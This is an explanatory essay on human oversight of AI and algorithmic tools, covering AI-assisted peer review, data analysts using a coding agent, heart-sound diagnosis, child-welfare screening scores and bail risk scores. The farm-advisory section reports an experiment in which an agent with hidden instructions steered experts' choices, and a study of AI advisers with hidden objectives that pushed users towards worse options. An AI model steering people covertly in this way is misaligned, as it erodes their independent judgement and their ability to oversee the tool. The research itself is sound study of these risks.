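Tan and colleagues measure accuracy by squared error, so missing by two points counts four times as much as missing by one. Under this measure, the best prediction for a paper is the average outcome of all papers with the same scores. Let S be the set of factors that people judge. The variance of Y then divides into two parts:

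Var(Y) = variance that the predictions explain + average squared error

The left side is the same whichever factors people judge. The best set S is therefore the one whose predictions explain the most variance.

Now take a single factor j and divide its human score into the part that a linear formula can predict from the AI scores and a remainder, rⱼ. Asking a person adds only rⱼ, since the software already has the rest. If the outcome depends on the scores in a linear way, the prediction is:

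average outcome + (AI term) + bⱼ × rⱼ

Here bⱼ is the factor's relevance, meaning how much the outcome changes when the remainder rises by one unit. The AI term is the same whichever factor is chosen. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with the AI scores, the variances simply add up, and asking about factor j explains an extra

bⱼ² × Var(rⱼ)

The best factor to send to a person is the one with the highest value of this product. Suppose three factors have these invented figures:

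| Factor | Relevance (b) | Variance the AI cannot predict | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0100 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| Clarity | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |

Clarity is the most relevant factor but comes last, because the AI scores already predict almost exactly what a person would say about it.

By the same formula, disagreement between the AI and people is a poor guide to which parts people must judge. If the AI always scores novelty 0.3 too high, it disagrees with people on every paper, but the software can recover the human score by subtracting 0.3. The unpredictable variance is then zero, so asking a person would add nothing. If the AI instead gives nearly every paper the same novelty score, it may disagree with people less on average but miss the differences between papers.

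When the budget allows more than one factor, the three best single factors may not form the best set of three, because factors can overlap. Ten factors give only 120 possible sets of three, so a computer can evaluate them all.

### The test on 3,408 papers

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of accepted and rejected papers. They divided each assessment into ten factors: claims and evidence, originality, significance, experimental design, clarity, reproducibility, related work, limitations, ethics and societal impact, and potential for future work.

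Three language models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the papers on every factor. The researchers chose cheap models because they envisioned a first pass over large numbers of papers. To get human scores, they had a language model read each published review and estimate what the reviewer thought about each factor. They then fitted prediction formulas to 80% of the papers and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits.

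The models were poor reviewers on their own. When asked for an overall score from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini missed the reviewers' average by about 1.87 points, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that ICLR had rejected. A formula fitted to its ten factor scores was more accurate, with an error of 0.711 points. Using all ten human factor scores instead reduced the error to 0.481. The table shows the results of adding two or three human scores to the AI's ten.

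| How the human-judged factors were chosen | Error with two | Error with three |
|---|---|---|
| Highest product of squared relevance and unpredictable variance | 0.486 | 0.475 |
| Fixed list: evidence, originality, significance | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| Largest predicted disagreement between AI and people | 0.564 | 0.545 |
| At random | 0.580 | 0.551 |
| Relevance alone | 0.616 | 0.564 |

With three human scores, the error was 0.475, about the same as with all ten. The result was similar for the other models, although with Gemini the error was slightly higher with three human scores than with ten (0.510 against 0.497). Choosing by relevance alone was often worse than choosing at random, which is consistent with the clarity example.

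When people could judge only three of the ten factors, the rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, whichever model supplied the AI scores. An editor could get the same result by printing those three questions on a form. Versions that could choose different factors for different papers did not reliably beat the fixed list. In a simulation where the AI's blind spots differed between kinds of case, a flexible rule did better once it had about 500 to 1,000 training examples, so the ICLR result may not carry over to fields with more varied cases. A stronger model with different blind spots might also lead to a different list.

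The human factor scores and the outcome came from the same reviews, which makes the closeness of 0.475 and 0.481 less impressive. A reviewer who gave a paper 3 out of 10 probably also wrote harshly about its evidence, so the factor scores partly repeat the outcome. Tan and colleagues checked this by using factor scores from one review to predict the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Together, all ten of that reviewer's factor scores improved on the AI's prediction by only 0.016 to 0.043 points. Two well-chosen factors provided 86% to 94% of this small improvement.

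Part of the drop occurs because reviewers often disagree, so one reviewer's opinion is an unreliable guide to the others'. The measure is also flawed, because if one reviewer spots a fatal error that the others missed, her score makes the prediction less accurate even though she is right. A rule trained this way selects the human judgements that best predict what reviewers usually conclude, and these may not be the judgements that best show whether a paper is sound.

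### The factor that the rule never chooses

At the budgets in the study, the rule never sent ethics and societal impact to a person. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed this factor. When a review did not mention a factor, the researchers entered a neutral score of 0.5, so the human ethics scores had almost no variance.

Suppose reviewers give 2% of papers an ethics score of 0 and the rest 0.5. The variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5² = 0.0049. Even if the AI could predict none of this variance, a relevance of 0.5 would give a product of about 0.0012, an eighth of the figure for evidence in the earlier example. Yet the ethical problem might be the best reason to reject those few papers. The rule minimises average error, and a serious problem in one paper out of 50 barely affects the average.

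Low variance also doesn't show that the other papers were harmless. Some reviewers may not have thought about ethics, but the neutral score makes it look as if they had. If a conference followed the rule, it would stop asking about ethics and collect even less evidence that the question was needed.

Tan and colleagues propose protecting such factors. Before the rule runs, the conference decides that a person must always judge ethics. This uses one question from the budget, and the rule allocates the rest to other factors. With GPT-5-mini and a budget of three, protecting ethics raised the error from 0.475 to 0.487, about the same as the error with a budget of two. Increasing the budget to four brought it back to 0.475. Across 36 combinations of model, method and budget, the error with ethics protected stayed within 0.0071 points of the error with one fewer freely chosen factor.

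Protecting a factor in this way takes little effort, and Tan and colleagues sensibly recommend it as the default. They suggest privacy, safety and legal compliance as other candidates. But protection works only for dangers that someone foresaw. For example, none of the ten factors obviously covers a suspicion that a paper's authors invented their data, and no selection rule can select a factor that isn't on the list. A reviewer who reads the whole paper might still notice the problem and mention it, but one who answers three set questions has less reason to.

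### What real reviewers might do

No reviewer took part in the study. Tan and colleagues describe it as a retrospective proxy whose accuracy figures are probably too high, and they call for a trial with real reviewers before any consequential use. They make no claim about hours saved. A reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge its evidence, so answering three questions instead of ten might save only some writing.

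*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people rated a paper submitted to ICLR in 2025, using an AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four found the task easier than writing a full review. The area chair, the senior researcher who recommends a decision, rejected the paper, as ICLR had. The narrower range of scores might mean that the critique helped people agree, or that it steered them all to the same view. A test on one paper can't settle which, but if shared critiques do narrow the range, an area chair would lose the warning that a split between 3 and 8 provides.

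### Records, audits and the order of judgement

Tan and colleagues intend the software's prediction to inform the person who decides, and say that using it to accept or reject papers automatically would be a misuse. The area chair should see the AI's scores and reasons for every factor, the human judgements, and a record of which factors no person judged. She should also be able to override the recommendation, ask for more factors or order a full review. Without the record, she could mistake a page of ten scores for a complete review when people supplied only three of them.

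They also recommend asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's reasoning, although that order made little difference in the mammography experiment with altered ratings.

Tan and colleagues' main protection against unexamined AI errors is a full human review of a random sample of papers. A reviewer's mistake usually affects one paper, but a language model can make the same mistake on every paper of a certain kind. A random sample includes papers on which the software's scores raised no suspicion, and the full reviews provide new data for checking whether the chosen factors are still the right ones. They also want separate checks on different groups of papers, because errors concentrated in one group can disappear in an average.

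They do not say how large the sample should be. Suppose the AI makes the same mistake on 1% of papers. If a conference with 3,408 submissions fully reviewed 5% of them, or 170 papers, the sample would have about an 18% chance of containing none of the affected papers (0.99¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.18). Reviewing 10% would reduce this to about 3%, though the reviewers would still have to notice the mistake.

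## Analysts and physicians: who settles a judgement call?

A full review of a sample of cases can find mistakes, but professionals also make judgement calls, in which competent colleagues could defend either option. If a program influences those choices in one direction, a reviewer looking for errors will see nothing wrong. Whether people catch a program's errors is therefore a separate question from whose preferences prevail when there is no right answer. In autumn 2026, researchers published a randomised trial with physicians on the first question and one with data analysts on the second.

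### The farm advisory programme

Many professionals now hand analysis to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the computing while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a measure caused, to analyse data and advise a client.

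The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, about 40% of whom had enrolled. Its board wanted to know whether to extend or end the service, and the test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3–4%. The board had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to make four choices before they could give an estimate and a recommendation.

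| Choice | Options | Why the answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice to buy more fertiliser may raise yield per hectare but not yield per unit of cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for known differences | Enrolled farms may have been better run from the start |
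| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | The farmers who enrolled may be those with most to gain |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or weight by production | Large and small farms may benefit differently |

According to an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

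Suppose, for example, that one large farm grows half the crop and gains nothing from the advice, while nine small farms grow the other half and gain 5% each. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is (0 + 9 × 5)/10 = 4.5%, and the service passes. If farms count by production, the gain is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5%, and it fails. Both calculations are correct. It makes sense for a cooperative to count farms equally if it cares about its typical member, or by production if it cares about its total harvest.

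For each of the four choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

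### What the coin flips settled

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some would have chosen that option anyway, so the agent's effect is clearer when we compare analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. On average, the share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other.

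The two figures are consistent. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched its option by chance, which brings the total that matched to 86% (72 + 14).

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But by that stage the agent had already influenced how the analysts calculated the estimate in front of them, so the smaller effect doesn't show that they kept control of the recommendation. The four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but it fits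 how the board's threshold worked.

Much of the agent's influence came before the analyst had taken a side. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference first, and it rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently. KIberblick reports that in 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

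The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference. But a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and a smaller study suggests that expertise helps. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test that a large American company sets for job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to divide the task and check the agent's work. The two findings can both be true, because expertise helps people find invalid work and the agent's choices in the farm analysis were not invalid.

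### What the analysts said about it

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences, and those who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

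The 15% figure doesn't prove that the others were unaware of the agent's influence. People explaining a choice normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But a manager would be wrong to read these justifications as evidence of independent judgement. Reviewers who are asked for their reasons on a form may repeat the software's. The log of the analyst's conversation with the agent would be more useful, because it shows who proposed each choice and whether anyone discussed the alternative.

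People also leave out influences that have nothing to do with AI when they explain their judgements. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

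Asking users whether the advice was helpful would be no better a test. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, with an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be best, and some advisers had a hidden objective of promoting a worse one. These advisers moved preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet between 76% and 87% of people called these advisers helpful, so their satisfaction hardly reflected the errors they were making.

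### How far the result reaches

The farm analysis was a single task with synthetic data, and no real farmer could be harmed by the result. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist whose reputation depended on the report might well argue back more. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. The 72-point effect is too large for this to explain much of it, but the late registration is another reason to be cautious about the smaller effects.

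A further objection is that the researchers had told the agent to take sides, but the agent wasn't neutral without that instruction either. It made the same five choices in 91% of control runs. In ordinary use, it may therefore settle judgement calls by a fixed default rather than at random. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using the same model could arrive at a false consensus.

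A rough calculation shows how this might happen. If two analysts choose independently and both options are equally popular, their reports will match on all four choices about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If each follows the same default 86% of the time, they will match on any one choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). A board that paid for a second opinion could mistake the agent's habits for agreement between experts. The problem would be smaller on tasks where the agent's choices vary more.

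Another 11 analysts worked without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of their analyses (about six of 11), against 6% (about three of 50) for analysts with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 with the agent. These analysts had chosen to work without the agent, so the gap may partly reflect who they were. It is still quite plausible that the agent prevented errors while it settled the judgement calls. A manager who counted only errors would see the improvement but miss any shift in who settled those calls.

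### Heart sounds and a failing program

A heart sound is either normal or abnormal, so researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings with the help of a supposed AI system. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were medical students in their final year. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants an extra clue.

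Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the program was always wrong, every mistake in the last block meant the participant had ended up agreeing with the program, which happened about 42% of the time.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed it.

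Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the program's answer, and could then revise their classification. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that judging first would help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, little better than guessing, against 65% for those who saw the program's answer first. I don't read this as proof that judging first does harm, because the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, but it gives no support to the researchers' hypothesis.

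Participants' initial answers, given before they saw the program's, stayed about equally accurate throughout. But their confidence in those answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the program. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the program.

That would have been a sensible inference from a false premise. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the program is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

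- program right, physician wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192
- physician right, program wrong: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

The odds favour the program by six to one, so the physician should usually defer to it. If the program's accuracy drops to 50%, the figures become 0.10 and 0.40, and the odds favour the physician by four to one. She cannot tell from a single disagreement which situation she is in. She gets no feedback on her answers, and someone has told her to expect the program to be right.

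The frequency of disagreement is more informative. In this example it rises from about 22% of cases to 50%, and to 80% if the program is always wrong. A hospital's computers could track that figure across all its physicians, but only if the physicians record their own answers before seeing the program's. Having physicians judge first may therefore be useful even if it doesn't protect the individual diagnosis. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice malfunctions.

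In the trial, a decline that might take months in a clinic happened within one session, and the blocks always came in the same order. The trial also isolated one small diagnostic task from everything else a doctor would know about the patient. A slow or intermittent fault could be harder to notice, and doctors would have less time to think about it in practice.

### Making people think first

Requiring people to answer before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to consider an alternative diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021),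 which found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance.

Cognitive forcing seemed to work better than explaining the software's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Cognitive forcing was more reliable in tasks with a single decision.

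Later tests have been less encouraging. When 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, especially among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The approach also failed in the heart-sound trial, and radiologists who read mammograms before seeing altered ratings did only slightly better than those who saw the ratings first.

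A likely reason is that cognitive forcing makes people form their own answer without making them keep it. The participants in the heart-sound trial formed good first impressions and then gave some of them up. One remedy would be to have someone else settle the disagreement. If a physician's first answer differs from the program's, the case could go to a colleague who sees neither answer, much as breast screening programmes send disputed scans to a consensus meeting. At the disagreement rates in the example above, colleagues would review about one case in five while the program works properly.

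### Both sides, or a later recommendation

For judgement calls, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. They tested neither proposal. Two-sided advice addresses the cause they identify, since their agent deceived nobody and influenced people by arguing for only one option. The order or quality of the arguments could still favour one option. Repeating the trial with two-sided advice would show how much of the 72-point effect remains.

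Asking for the expert's view first looks less promising, because analysts who had already stated a view kept it only 40% of the time. Still, analysts overall rejected the agent's option only 14% of the time. Having a view beforehand may offer some protection, or stubborn people may be more likely to form one.

Two-sided advice is less suitable when a question has a right answer. A program that can recognise a heart murmur nine times in ten should report the murmur, and adding a well-written argument that the heart sounds normal would only make its answer less useful.

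An AI system could also hold back its recommendation until late in the process. Where there is a right answer, a late recommendation can work as a second check, as with the German screening alert that appeared only after a radiologist had cleared a scan. In the farm analysis, though, holding back the recommendation to extend or end the service would have achieved little, because the four earlier choices had largely determined it. The agent would have to withhold its preference at each of those choices until the analyst had considered both options. That takes more of the analyst's time, and it requires someone to notice each choice, when an agent writing code can pick a weighting in one line without mentioning that there was another.

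Making such lines visible is a small step, and some evidence supports it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which users were better able to check and steer a data analysis when it was divided into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

### When to defer

Refusing good advice also does harm. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without decision-support software, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The software gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but the cardiologists' error rate improved only slightly with its help. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is deceptively low, and those errors persisted even when the software indicated the correct diagnosis.

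When a question has a right answer, it is reasonable to defer to software that is more accurate than the person on that kind of case, provided someone keeps checking that it still is. The cardiologists would have done better to defer more often. The participants in the heart-sound trial had a figure for past accuracy, but nobody was checking whether it still held.

Judgement calls can't be compared on accuracy, so the rule used to choose factors in peer review can't identify which of them need a person. That depends on whether the choice changes the result and whose preferences should settle it. An analyst with no view on weighting loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion if both weightings lead to the same recommendation. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) sensibly proposes that whoever signs an analysis should be able to explain why its choices fit the question and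 how other choices might change the conclusions.

An agent makes that standard easier to meet. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the farm analysis, and a program can run them all. If 15 of them clear the board's threshold, the analyst can reasonably leave the choices to the agent and say so in the report. If only eight do, neither the agent nor the analyst should settle the matter alone. The board should decide whether it cares more about its typical member or its total harvest, because the cooperative's members can hold the board to account for that decision.

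## Caseworkers and judges who may override a risk score

The data analysts took their agent's preferred option 86% of the time. Public officials who receive a computer-generated risk score reject its suggestion much more often. Researchers have studied the results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect, and in Dane County, Wisconsin, which scores people who have just been arrested.

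### What follows a call to the hotline

When someone in Allegheny County reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener takes down the allegation and checks the family's names against county records. State law requires an investigation if the report concerns physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, the county can choose to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), these discretionary reports make up about four-fifths of the total.

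Screeners have run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on child welfare referrals since August 2016. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes how it works. The developers fitted a formula to nearly 77,000 earlier referrals, using 800 items from the county's records. The formula estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and the screener sees the result as a score from 1 to 20. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that prediction because a repeat report can have causes other than serious abuse.

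| Score and ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1–12, all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| All other cases | The number | None |

Intake supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. If the county investigates, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The score can therefore influence whether someone visits the family but has no direct effect on whether a court removes the child.

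Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm because it reflects officials' decisions. If courts used to remove the children of disabled parents too readily, a formula fitted to those removals will rate similar parents as risky. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a concern that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The radio station WESA (2023) carried a report that several people had filed civil rights complaints and that Justice Department lawyers had encouraged them. No outcome appears to be public. The tool remains in use, according to the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

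### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found something in a family's records. Staff saw wrong scores as a result, although most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 discretionary referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch.

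At the time, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed to screen the report out. But staff investigated only 66% of the cases labeled mandatory, and 57% of those labeled so by mistake.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, but only around 30% of the others. Of those they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest. Since investigators never see the score, this is fairly good evidence that the screeners had recognised real problems.

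Screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, which matters because the same pattern would appear if they had simply ignored it. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved the mandatory label. Within that group, staff were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they had seen, even one more than 12 points too low. If families with wrongly low scores shared in the increase, the displayed scores can't explain all of it. Perhaps staff learned from the tool which records to take seriously, or something else changed, though De-Arteaga and colleagues know of no new policy or shift in the type of calls.

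Staff rarely caught scores that were too high, except in the top bracket. A caller's description can reveal a danger that a low score doesn't reflect, but staff probably find it harder to tell from a call that a family with a high score is safe.

The fault affected the data going into the score, but screeners were able to make the corrections because they could still open the correct records and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since the launch would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who inherit an automated plant.

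### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. Shortly after they published their results, the county told them their data contained errors and sent a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the whole analysis with the new data. The table shows the corrected shares of children in discretionary referrals whom the county investigated, and the shares it would have investigated if the tool had decided alone.

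| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool alone would have produced a much wider gap between the races than workers using it did. This is partly because following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children of both races, but the ratio between the races was also lower for workers with the tool (1.16) than for the tool alone (1.36). However, the first two rows suggest that the paper's title overstates the finding. The workers' gap had hardly changed since before the tool, so they may have kept to their earlier practice more than they corrected the software.

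The county argues that the tool reduces racial gaps. Its review cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which estimated that the gap in investigations among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, using reports that the tool does not affect as a comparison. The county has an interest in the result, but Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a similar one from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, where giving workers a score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. It may be that workers with a score treat families more equally than workers without one, and that both treat them more equally than the score alone would.

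The correction reversed the accuracy result. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were right for 46.5%. In the new data, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and workers using it for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data can show which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself, because it scores workers on how well they predict the tool's targets, while the workers were trying to judge something else.

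### What the workers knew

The score draws on administrative records, and the screener also hears the call. Suppose a teacher reports that a boy came to school without a coat, and his family has a long history with the agency. The same day, a neighbour reports that a toddler has been alone since last night, and the toddler's family has never had contact with any public service. The records could give the boy a high score and the toddler a low one, but after hearing both calls, the screener would have good reason to send someone to the toddler first.

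Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny's screeners in 2022. According to the county's review, screeners used details of the allegation to explain what was causing the family's problems, and relied on the score or overruled it accordingly. But they did not know which data the score used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to learn how it behaved. Some felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

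Screeners have a harder time adding to a risk score when they don't know what it includes. They may count an earlier removal twice if they don't know the score already reflects it, or leave out the parents' current addiction treatment because they wrongly assume the score includes it.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the family's past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. These are sensible objections to this kind of score, but a caseworker can raise them in every case, and so can use them to defend a bad override as easily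 as a good one.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Dane County ran a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to test whether a score improves judges' decisions. People arrested there soon appear before a court commissioner, whom the research papers call a judge. The judge either releases them on a "signature bond", which costs nothing, or sets cash bail, which they must deposit before leaving jail.

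The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In the trial reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the judge and the lawyers on both sides received this information in a randomly selected half of hearings.

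Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The 2024 preprint of the paper gives the counts:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
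| Score signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without having seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points, so using a 75% agreement rate to measure the score's influence would greatly exaggerate it.

### Errors that nobody can observe

A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or by setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Only the first error can be observed, because nobody can see how a person on cash bail would have behaved after an unconditional release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are seen. The same problem affects child protection, where a court can remove a child only if the county has investigated the family.

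| | Would stay out of trouble on a signature bond | Would commit a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | Correct, observed | Error, observed |
| Judge sets cash bail | Error, unobserved | Correct, unobserved |

Random assignment provides a way around the problem. It makes the number of people in the first column about the same in both groups. If the judge correctly releases ten more of them with the score, there must be ten fewer for whom the judge sets bail unnecessarily. So:

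change in total errors = change in harmful releases − change in correct releases

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 600 who stay out of trouble and 150 who reoffend. With the score, the judge releases 610 who stay out of trouble and 145 who reoffend. The score has prevented 15 errors, 5 by reducing releases of people who reoffend and 10 by reducing detentions of people who would have stayed out of trouble, even though nobody knows how many errors the judge made in either group.

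The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have performed. When the judge's decision matches the score's recommendation, both are right or both are wrong. When the score recommends bail and the judge releases the person, the outcome shows which was right. The outcome doesn't show this when the score recommends release and the judge sets bail, as in the fourth row of the earlier table. The researchers therefore calculated how the score would compare with the judges if it had been right in as many of these cases as the data allow, and then if it had been wrong in as many as the data allow.

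### What the score changed

The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the score, whether the researchers counted new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. The score alone would have been harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Even in the range of estimates most favourable to the score, following it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did.

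Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the evidence favours the judge alone if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and they don't favour the score alone at any weighting. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers tested it, but that is weak evidence about current models.

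An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect. It found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, with little change in racial differences.

The final report covers the whole trial. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners gave a signature bond to 45% when they had the score and 58% when they did not. Although the score changed decisions, new crimes occurred in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it, and it had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

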